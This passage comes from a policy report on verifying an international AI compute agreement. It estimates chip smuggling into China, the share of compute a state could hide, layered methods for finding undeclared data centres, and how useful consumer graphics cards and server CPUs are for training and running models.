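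Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. CNAS also extrapolated from reported cases. In addition, its researchers found 132 online listings in China for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's market estimate relies heavily on CNAS's model, so the similarity between the two is only modest support for either.

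According to Epoch AI, the number of chips smuggled each year rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. Newer Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 total. An agreement that tracked only the number of missing chips would have greatly underestimated the growth in smuggled computing power.

### What the smuggling record can tell a treaty inspector

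Ordinary commercial records seem to be good at showing who first bought a chip but much worse at showing who has it now. In 2025, CNAS was still recommending that the US export-control bureau require notice whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. The bureau's enforcement budget was about $55 million a year, while CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported cases. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that enforcement gaps remain, even though exporters must trace end users down the supply chain. It wants stricter checks on intermediaries.

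The method used in the Megaspeed case is more encouraging. Comparing import records with an inventory of the machines revealed the discrepancy, and auditors under the MIRI draft treaty would make the same comparison for every large buyer. But investigations can be slow. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the bureau's hold on shipments to one company and the public indictment. Evidence that arrives two years late can still help a prosecutor, but a rival in the lock bargain needs it before the leader has trained anything dangerous.

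Smuggled chips enlarge the rival's fleet, so, like approved exports, they make a given American residual count for less in the relative test. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates to the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies otherwise owned at the end of 2025, against about 14.2 million for the five largest American owners:

| Smuggled H100e in China | Chinese total | American advantage | Unlocked share at which the two sides are equal |
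| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1 million | 13 times | 8% |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 10 times | 10% |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 8 times | 12% |
| 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 5 times | 19% |

China would therefore face an awkward choice in negotiations. Admitting to the chips would weaken its case for strict counting, while hiding them would breach any agreement that requires both sides to declare their chips.

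Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how many chips a state could conceal from inspectors. Smugglers need customers, and selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers there advertise and some of them talk to reporters. A government hiding its own chips would not need to advertise or move hardware across a border, and it would control the police and official records in its territory. These differences suggest that Epoch AI's 25% detection rate could be too high for state concealment.

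Other differences point the opposite way. American officials had no right to inspect buyers in China, while an agreement would let inspectors visit sites, check purchases against inventories and watch new chips leave the factory. Many smuggling operations sold only a few dozen or a few hundred chips, but a state that wanted to train a large model would need far more chips working together, with the power and staff to run them. The leader also has more to lose than a smuggler, because the rival could respond to a discovery by refusing licences for the whole locked fleet. These differences are too large to use the smuggling rate as a forecast, in either direction.

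### A forecast of the hidden share

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, deals directly with state concealment. In the scenario, the United States and China trace their existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other side can audit. The group describes this plan, "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

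A supplement to the scenario estimates with 80% confidence that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute out of the system, according to a reader who quotes it in an online discussion. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It counts a diversion as successful if the Americans have no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if they strongly suspect one.

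There are several other figures. The same reader gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which another participant describes as the amount before any allowance for detection. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a secondary account by the blogger Scott Alexander, says inspectors could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips. Alexander wrote some passages of the scenario but is not one of its authors.

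The table puts all of these on the same scale, assuming a world total of 200 million H100e. The last two columns assume that every hidden chip works on one training run at 40% of peak speed.

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100e | FLOP in 180 days | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the supplement's interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 145 |
| Scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 58 |
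| Median, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 9.3 × 10^27 | 19 |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1.7 × 10^28 | 10 |
| Alexander's figure | 1.5% | 3 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 10 |

The numbers are more consistent than they first appear. The 500,000 is an assumption for one storyline and lies in the lower part of the interval, while the 1.5 million is close to the middle. Alexander's 1.5% is probably the top of the interval, rounded up, since he writes that the United States could be confident of auditing "at least" 98.5%. That would make it a bad case rather than a central estimate. His 1.5% is easy to confuse with the 1.5 million, but 1.5% of 200 million is 3 million.

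Alexander also changes what the percentage refers to. He writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under audit, but the supplement's interval is a share of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute, so 1.4% of the world total would have been about a quarter of what they owned. China may own a larger share by the time of the deal in the scenario, but if its government hid 1.4% of the world's compute, it would still be hiding a considerably higher percentage of China's own.

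The forecast is optimistic about enforcement compared with the smuggling record. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or between 1.5% and 8% of the world's stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The bottom of that percentage range is slightly above the top of the forecast's. The difference comes partly from growth in the world's stock, since the forecast of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e overlaps with the estimated number already smuggled. Inspections and joint control of factories should also catch more than an underfunded export bureau did, but the forecast depends on both governments running them well from the start.

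The interval applies to China hiding chips from the United States, but under the lock bargain the United States might also hide chips from China. If it could have hidden the same share of the world's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e outside the register. The larger number is about 16% of the Chinese fleet, counting the median estimate of smuggled chips. American companies publish accounts and apply for building permits, which should help a foreign government count their data centres. But the American government would also have more chips from which to hide some. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the two governments could probably build secret projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else could.

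### How much a small share can do

In the scenario branch, the secret project has a quarter of one percent of the world's compute. Over 180 days, at 40% of peak speed, it could perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about six times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest figure it had published as of September 2025. The project could match Grok 4 in 29 days and reach 10^27 FLOP, the placeholder used earlier for a dangerous model, in 58 days. If it already had a finished model that needed eight H100s per copy, it could skip training and run more than 60,000 copies at once.

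The AI Futures Project can accept a hidden project of this size because its plan keeps both governments' declared fleets running. The secret project would be competing with companies that have hundreds of times as much compute, and Astral Codex Ten relays an estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. It also applies poorly to the lock bargain, where a breach stops the leader's declared fleet and only the rival's fleet is left to compete with the hidden chips. A leader that had hidden only 0.25% would still be far behind on the relative test, but the rival could take much less comfort from the absolute test.

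### Finding undeclared data centres

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two jobs: checking what owners declare, and checking that they have declared everything. They are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include every row of the table above. Drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, they describe six largely independent layers of verification. For undeclared sites, the layers would work as follows:

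| Layer | What it could do about an undeclared site | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Stop hidden chips that lack a valid licence | Current features are probably not secure enough, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps on AI servers | Support locked server enclosures, or work alongside checks on where chips went | The strongest taps require redesigned hardware |
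| Power meters and other sensors | Support the same enclosures, or work alongside the same checks | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report the site | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Expose contradictions in what people say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Find the site without the owner's cooperation | Other governments can't easily check the findings |

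Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, but this seems less reassuring for hidden sites. A network tap or power meter observes only the machines it is attached to, and nobody would attach one to an undeclared cluster. Layers that use these devices therefore need another way to find such a cluster. Baker and colleagues pair them with locked enclosures and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from the factory to their destruction. Locks have a similar limitation, since under the lock bargain a hidden chip made before the agreement has no lock. Someone must first find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with inspectors, informants and satellite images.

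That leaves chain-of-custody checks and people. In a chain-of-custody check, inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the register and confirm that each one is where it should be. The arithmetic is the same as for the sample tests of finished locks. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.25% are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 1,200 for the same chance, which is still small for a fleet of millions.

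Inspectors can only sample chips that are on the register, so the method is much stronger for new chips, which they can record at the factory, than for old ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge, though they think inspectors could retroactively verify the location and owner of many of them. They also suggest exempting people who own small numbers of chips, but any exemption adds to the number of chips that inspectors don't see.

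Mistakes in the register could also be confused with hidden chips. On the high estimate drawn earlier from Meta's Llama 3 training run, 9% of chips develop a fault in a year. If clerks wrongly recorded one in 36 of those faults, the errors would affect 0.25% of the fleet, the same share as the hidden project in the scenario. A sample would almost certainly find missing chips in either case. The inspectors would then have to work out whether the chips were missing because of careless bookkeeping or because they were in a secret data centre.

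Human sources don't depend on the register. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom AI companies credited on their models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is then 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30.

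A state would try to keep its project closer to the second case. Baker and colleagues expect that it might use a small, carefully vetted group and keep them under surveillance. They also warn that AI systems could take over much of the engineering, which would reduce the number of people who need to know. Some people, such as managers and maintenance staff, would probably still need to know, but perhaps too few for an outside government to rely on.

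Whistleblowing has a good record in business regulation. CNAS notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. But someone who reports an employer to the government can expect legal protection and perhaps a reward, whereas an American engineer in the lock bargain would be reporting the American government to China. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reports and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, but the leader would have to permit both and resist treating informants as spies.

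Interviews have similar limits. Better lie detectors would make them more useful, and in the AI 2040 scenario they provide some of the confidence that no secret project survives to 2040. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Both governments in the bargain have large intelligence services, which may be the rival's best source on an undeclared site.

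Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and records from data-centre suppliers as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. These checks can still help indirectly, since evading them usually costs money and involves more people who might talk. With today's chips, a cluster of 500,000 H100e would draw roughly 500 megawatts, about 50 times the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the lower limit for reliable satellite detection. It would be hard to miss on a single site. More efficient chips would draw less power, and splitting the cluster across several smaller sites would make each one less conspicuous, though the owner would then have to make the sites work together.

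The layers can also fail together, which lowers their combined chance of finding a site. If chain-of-custody checks, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance, the combined chance would be about 94%. But one group of loyal, closely watched employees could frustrate both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would fall to about 88%. If the same secrecy also defeated the intelligence services, the chance would fall to 75%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well any of the layers works against a state. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear.

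They recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The inspecting side would ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, and then call for a temporary pause of some clusters or impose a partial penalty. Each step takes time, and in the scenario branch the project needs only 58 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under the lock bargain, the rival can act faster by declining to renew some licences while the investigation continues. But that would idle declared chips and leave the suspected site running, and if a clerical error explained the missing chips, the rival would have shut down legitimate data centres needlessly.

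## Consumer graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards use chips closely related to those in data-centre accelerators. They draw a game's images by doing a huge number of simple calculations at once, and neural networks need the same kind of work. Nobody should have a data-centre accelerator at home, but shops sell gaming cards to anyone. An agreement that locked only the accelerators would therefore leave every gaming card outside the locks, and their owners would be breaking no rule. The most capable cards are Nvidia's last two top models, the GeForce RTX 4090, released in late 2022, and the RTX 5090, released in January 2025.

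### The cards beside data-centre chips

The table compares consumer graphics cards with the H100 and the B200, a data-centre chip from the Blackwell generation. The figures for gaming cards come mostly from Nvidia's technical paper on its Blackwell gaming chips, and those for data-centre chips from its data sheets. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2025) gives that card's launch price. Nvidia publishes no list price for its data-centre chips, so the H100 price is the one implied by the MIRI draft treaty.

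| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 165 | 210 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Fastest link to other cards (GB a second, both directions) | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | about $31,000 | no list price |

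Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, 16 times the speed in the table. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and applies only when the chip can skip many of the zeros in a network, which ordinary training rarely allows. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the speed falls to 419 trillion.

The gaming cards' peak speed halves again for training. To multiply two matrices, a chip adds up long rows of products, and rounding errors accumulate if it keeps the running total in 16 bits. Training therefore normally uses 32-bit totals, which the gaming cards handle at half speed. The H100's figure already assumes 32-bit totals. On this basis, one H100 has the peak speed of about five RTX 5090s or six RTX 4090s.

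Links between cards differ even more. Nvidia's data-centre chips have NVLink, a fast direct connection. The two gaming cards lack it and communicate over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection inside a computer. The 5090's PCI Express link has about a seventh of the capacity of the H100's NVLink.

The 5090 also uses nearly four times as much power per operation as the H100. About 17,000 of these cards would draw 10 megawatts, roughly the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site, before counting cooling or the computers around them. Their combined peak speed would be less than 4,000 H100e, compared with roughly 10,000 H100e for a data-centre site of the same power. A large hidden cluster of gaming cards would therefore be easier to spot than an equally fast cluster of accelerators.

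### A study of Chinese stockpiling

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined how many cards a determined buyer could collect. It appears to date from 2024, before the RTX 5090 was released, since it urges Congress to approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025. Its concern was Chinese buyers, who could not legally import the best data-centre chips but had fairly good access to gaming cards. News reports at the time described Chinese workshops that fitted gaming cards with more memory or rebuilt them to suit data centres.

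IAPS simulated Chinese purchases of consumer graphics cards through 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally but avoid buying so many that the US government tightens the rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and card policy doesn't change much. The second scenario assumes massive investment and serves as an upper bound, because imports on that scale would probably provoke a response. The third assumes better enforcement, which reduces legal access and makes buyers rely partly on smugglers. IAPS also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would handle large AI jobs.

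It concluded that a well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would not keep pace with the frontier, and would probably amount to a fifth or less of the compute available from China's own AI chips.

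These cards are attractive because of their price. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar than data-centre chips. The specifications above give a similar result. At its launch price, the 5090 delivers 3.3 times as many operations per dollar as the H100 with 32-bit totals, and 6.6 times as many with 16-bit totals. If buyers had to pay $4,000 a card instead, the lower figure would fall to 1.6.

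Newer hardware has made consumer cards look worse for training. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. But the H100's peak speed is already nearly five times the 5090's, and the B200's is nearly eleven times the 5090's. The 5090 is 27% faster than its predecessor and has a third more memory, while the B200 has more than twice the H100's speed and memory.

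IAPS also expected Chinese demand for gaming cards to depend on the alternatives, including smuggled accelerators, which turned out to be plentiful. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 3.2 million RTX 5090s. Smugglers may therefore have supplied, mostly within two years, as much computing speed as IAPS thought a large stockpile of gaming cards could provide in ten.

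The rules that IAPS described required a licence to export high-end cards to China, but the export bureau could grant an exception because the cards were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". Nvidia also makes slower versions for China, including the RTX 5090 D, which stay below the control threshold. These rules matter little to the lock bargain, because an American government gathering cards at home would need no licence. It would still have to keep a large purchase secret from its rival until it was ready to break the agreement.

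### How many cards exist and how many a state could gather

Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, so the number of top cards in use is a rough guess. Suppose manufacturers ship 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, close to market researchers' counts for 2024, and the 4090 and 5090 make up 2% to 5% of them. Over the four years since the 4090 launched, that gives 140 million cards, including 2.8 to 7 million of the two top models. Actual shipments are uneven, and Tom's Hardware's *GPU sales skyrocketed 27% last quarter* (2025) attributed one jump partly to buyers' fear of tariffs. The assumed share of top models is less certain than the shipment figure and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

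The top cards would have a combined peak speed of 0.5 to 1.3 million H100e, at an average of 0.19 H100e each. That is 2% to 4% of the 31 million H100e of AI chips sold by mid-2026. The other 135 million or so cards are cheaper, but they would total more than 5 million H100e if they averaged the speed of an RTX 3070, a mid-range card from 2020. However, a 3070 has only 8 GB of memory, and these cards are in homes, offices and storage all over the world.

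A government could gather only a small part of this. If a third of the top cards are in the United States, Americans own roughly 0.9 to 2.3 million of them. If the government persuaded one owner in ten to sell, it would get between 90,000 and 230,000 cards, or about 18,000 to 44,000 H100e. It would then have to test used cards from many manufacturers and find computers, power supplies and cooling for them.

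New cards would be a better source. On the same assumptions, manufacturers ship between 0.7 and 1.75 million top cards a year. A year's supply would provide 150,000 to 370,000 H100e, the larger of which is about a fifth of the Chinese fleet at the end of 2025, including the median estimate of smuggled chips. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for these cards, so the United States could not count on new deliveries during a crisis. It would have to stockpile cards beforehand, when gamers would complain about shortages and the rival would be watching for such purchases.

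### Why peak speed overstates their value for training

Memory is the first difficulty. During training, a computer typically stores about 16 bytes for each of the model's parameters:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust the parameter
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that help set the size of each adjustment

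A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

70 × 10^9 × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB.

That fills 47 RTX 4090s or 35 RTX 5090s, compared with 14 H100s or 7 B200s. The 4090s would have less than 1% of their memory free. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of each calculation, so a real run would require more cards.

Once the model is spread over many cards, the cards have to keep exchanging data. In one common method, each card stores a slice of the training state and processes its own share of the text. It fetches the parameters from the other cards for the forward pass through the network, fetches them again for the backward pass, and then exchanges gradients. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each of these three transfers is about 140 GB, so every card receives about 420 GB per training step.

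A 4090 can receive 32 GB a second over PCI Express, so the transfers take 13 seconds. If the card processes 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step, the arithmetic takes about 10 seconds at peak speed. Even if the transfers and the arithmetic overlap perfectly, the card spends a fifth of its time waiting for data. On an H100 with NVLink, the transfers take less than one second and the arithmetic takes almost two, so the card doesn't have to wait for data. Adding more 4090s would free some memory, but each card would still have to fetch nearly all the parameters.

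This simplified example leaves out the network between servers, which slows both kinds of chip. Engineers can also reduce the traffic by giving different layers of the model to different cards, storing some numbers less precisely, or using low-communication training, in which groups of machines exchange updates only occasionally. IAPS drew on the specialists' views and the literature, and expected only somewhat lower throughput from consumer cards, mainly because of their lower speed and memory bandwidth. But it assumed a substantial engineering effort and noted problems with driver software, the shape of the cards and access to technical support.

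To allow for this disagreement, the next table uses two estimates of the useful share of an RTX 5090's peak speed, 40%, as in the earlier examples, and 20%. For each, it shows how long stockpiles of these cards would take to reach 10^27 FLOP, the placeholder for a dangerous model.

| RTX 5090s | Peak speed | Power for the cards alone | Days at 40% | Days at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 | 63,000 H100e | 173 MW | 460 | 921 |
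| 1 million | 210,000 H100e | 575 MW | 138 | 276 |
| 3 million | 630,000 H100e | 1,725 MW | 46 | 92 |

The rows differ by about a factor of three, so enforcement as effective as IAPS hoped would move a buyer up one row. For a buyer who would otherwise have a million cards, that would add roughly a year to the run at 40% and nearly two years at 20%.

Consumer cards could easily supply enough computation to train smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. Even at 20% of peak speed, 300,000 cards could do GPT-4's training computation in 19 days and GPT-5's in two months. IAPS's conclusion about what a stockpile could train therefore still seems right, but those models are no longer at the frontier.

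### Running finished models

Gaming cards do much better at inference than at training. Running a finished model doesn't require gradients, precise copies or running averages, and developers can compress its parameters to about 4 bits each, usually with a modest loss of quality. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits in one card's memory by counting 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than a gigabyte) for the model's record of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 GiB for software. The limit is about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on a 5090. Training the 27-billion-parameter model would require at least 18 RTX 4090s by the 16-byte rule.

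Longer answers lower the limit. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the record takes up about 15 GiB. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, that leaves room for only about 11 billion parameters on a 4090 and 25 billion on a 5090, unless developers compress the record as well.

Generation speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model occupies about 14.6 GB, so a 5090 could generate at most about 120 tokens a second for one user, compared with 230 for an H100. That is more than half the H100's speed at about a fifteenth of the price. Doubleword, which sells AI processing for jobs that can wait, claims in *Chasing Cheap Tokens* that consumer cards halved its cost per token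 relative to H100s. This is the vendor's own figure, and the saving is much smaller than the difference in card prices would suggest.

The models that fit on one card are usually less than a year or so behind the best ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the test scores of leading open models that fit on a single top gaming card with those of the best models of any kind. The average lag depended on the measure:

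| Measure | What it tests | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on models that anyone can download, included no newer measurement of this kind in late November 2026.

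Epoch AI's newer data allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which is within the 5090's limit for short conversations. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The best models passed that score between 31 March and 16 April 2025, so the implied lag is 10 to 11 months. This comparison rests on one model, whose score has a wide margin of error. Compressing the model to 4 bits might also lower its score.

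A lag of this length may matter a lot in cyber operations. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model of any size was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Models small enough for one card are probably further behind, but a state could run hundreds of thousands of them.

The leader in the lock bargain could run its own models on consumer cards, not just downloadable ones, by making smaller versions that fit on single cards or by dividing a large model among several. The model assumed in earlier examples fills the memory of eight H100s, 640 GB, which equals that of 20 RTX 5090s. A million of these cards could therefore hold 50,000 copies, slightly more than the 375,000 H100e in the first example could hold, although their combined peak speed is only 210,000 H100e.

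Slow links between cards are less of a problem for running a model than for training one. If each card stores a few of the model's layers, it only has to pass a small intermediate result to the next card for each token. Each answer would be slow because the cards work in turn, but the group could handle many requests at once. A rival that judged gaming cards only by peak speed would underestimate how many AI workers they could support.

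### Whether to lock them

Locks would be easiest to add to new top cards. Nvidia controls the design and TSMC makes the chips, so inspectors could check the locks before the cards reached shops instead of visiting homes. After a few years, a leader that broke the agreement would find fewer usable recent cards. A lock would be especially valuable if future gaming cards had much more memory, because the extra memory would help with both training and inference.

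Licensing consumer cards would place a considerable burden on owners. Someone who bought a card to play games would need regular permission from a foreign government, and the card might stop working if that government quarrelled with their own. A computer without an internet connection would need another way to receive licences. Renewals could also let the key-holder record which cards were active, unless the system hid this information.

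Even a very reliable system would make mistakes at this scale. If 5 million cards each renewed a licence once a month, the key-holder would issue 60 million licences a year. One wrongful refusal in 10,000 would shut off 6,000 cards a year, and their owners would have no data-centre staff to fix the problem. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative overhead of 5% to 10% would add $100 to $200 to the cost of a 5090. The percentage might be higher for consumer cards, because they were considering chips that cost many times as much.

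Locks on new cards would not affect the millions already in use, and recalling those would be very unpopular. Even locks on every card would not stop slow inference. *Capacity over TFLOPS*, a 2026 study of medical language models, ran a compressed model with 27 billion parameters on the main processors of two ordinary PCs. The model ran at 2.4 tokens a second on a 2022 desktop and 0.6 on a machine with a 2018 mobile processor, which is too slow for conversation but adequate for jobs that can run overnight.

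Software controls don't make up for the lack of chip locks on consumer graphics cards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run. The ratings cover services from large commercial providers, and the paper treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on that coverage. It rates none of the methods as adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

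IAPS favours measures that ordinary owners would hardly notice. It recommends that manufacturers make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre chips, withdraw warranties and support from cards used in data centres, and look more closely at suspicious buyers. Nvidia's driver licence already prohibits data-centre use. A state breaking a treaty would ignore the licence and the warranty, but limits built into the hardware would still apply. IAPS notes that Nvidia has restricted the AI performance of some gaming cards. Computing 32-bit totals at half speed hinders training without affecting most games. Inference is harder to hinder this way because it relies on memory and bandwidth, which also benefit games.

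For the lock bargain, limiting large collections of cards seems a better starting point than locking every card. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e equals about 77 RTX 5090s at one site, which would cost around $154,000 at launch prices. An agreement could require anyone with that many cards to register them and have inspectors check large orders against the register. A household with one or two cards would be far below the threshold. The rival would still have to include the scattered cards in its estimate of the residual, with separate figures for training and inference, and watch for signs that the leader was collecting them.

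## Supercomputers and ordinary server processors

Even an agreement that covered gaming cards would probably leave out the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs the software in every server. A CPU can do all the arithmetic an accelerator does, but more slowly. Governments also own supercomputers for weather, physics and weapons research. Some use only CPUs, while others contain tens of thousands of accelerators. Researchers have trained an entire language model, Fugaku-LLM, on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that uses only CPUs.

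### Fugaku-LLM

Seven Japanese institutions built Fugaku-LLM, partly because GPUs were scarce and they wanted to show that the Fugaku supercomputer could train a large language model without them. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) gives the model's size as 13 billion parameters. The team trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese, using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, each with one Fujitsu A64FX CPU.

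Most training software assumes GPUs, so the team had to adapt it. They ported Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program that divides a model among many processors, and combined three ways of dividing the work. Their changes made matrix multiplication six times faster and communication three times faster. A state that turned to CPUs in a crisis without this preparation would at first waste most of the processors' speed, but it could start from the team's public code.

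Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, and 9.18 on the test's humanities and social science questions. Tokyo Tech calls the 5.5 average the best among open models trained in Japan on original data. The comparison leaves out Japanese models that were built from foreign ones.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out the adjustments. The total is therefore

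6 × 13 × 10^9 × 380 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 17,000 times as much as Fugaku-LLM, and that GPT-4 took about 700 times as much as Fugaku-LLM. The MIRI draft treaty would have required supervision of Fugaku-LLM's training, which was far below the treaty's 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban.

The team used only 8.7% of Fugaku. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggested that the whole machine could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both figures are 11.5 times those of the original run, so training would take 132 times as much computation, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. Since the whole machine is only 11.5 times larger than the part the team used, the run would take 11.5 times as long as the original.

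### Why CPUs are slower, and what matrix extensions change

CPU designers use much of the chip to make a few dozen cores good at unpredictable programs, whereas accelerator designers fill theirs with arithmetic units. Each of the A64FX's 48 computing cores has two vector units, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers. Each core performs 128 half-precision (16-bit) operations per clock cycle, so at 2 GHz the whole chip reaches 12.3 trillion per second. *CORTEX* (2024), a paper on brain simulation, gives the same peak. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, each performing about 4,096 such operations per cycle, and is 80 times faster overall.

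Matrix extensions narrow the gap by adding small matrix units to the CPU. Intel's version is called AMX, and Arm, whose designs many other companies use, calls its version SME. An ordinary vector instruction might multiply two rows of 16 numbers pair by pair, giving 16 products. SME's outer-product instruction multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other, giving 256 products from the same 32 inputs. On Intel's server chips, AMX raises the peak to 1,024 16-bit operations per core per cycle, eight times the vector units' peak.

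Matrix units help most when the chip can reuse the numbers it loads. NHR PerfLab Seminar's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025) calculates that multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes roughly *N*/2 operations for every number moved to or from memory. Training benefits because it multiplies large matrices. When a model generates one token at a time for one user, it multiplies a matrix by a single vector. Memory bandwidth then limits its speed, as on gaming cards, and matrix units help little.

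Matrix extensions are also spreading beyond supercomputers. *SMEPilot* (2026), a study of language models on Arm CPUs, lists Apple's M4 laptop chips, recent MediaTek and Qualcomm phone chips, and newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server chip as having Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). An agreement to lock every chip with a matrix unit would therefore have to cover phones.

### How many CPUs equal 10,000 H100s

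The largest versions of Intel's Xeon 6, a current server CPU, have up to 128 cores and use 400 to 500 watts, according to Intel. At 2 GHz, 128 cores with AMX would peak at about 262 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.26 H100e. The LX2, the CPU in China's LineShine supercomputer, has a similar peak of 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses 690 watts, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

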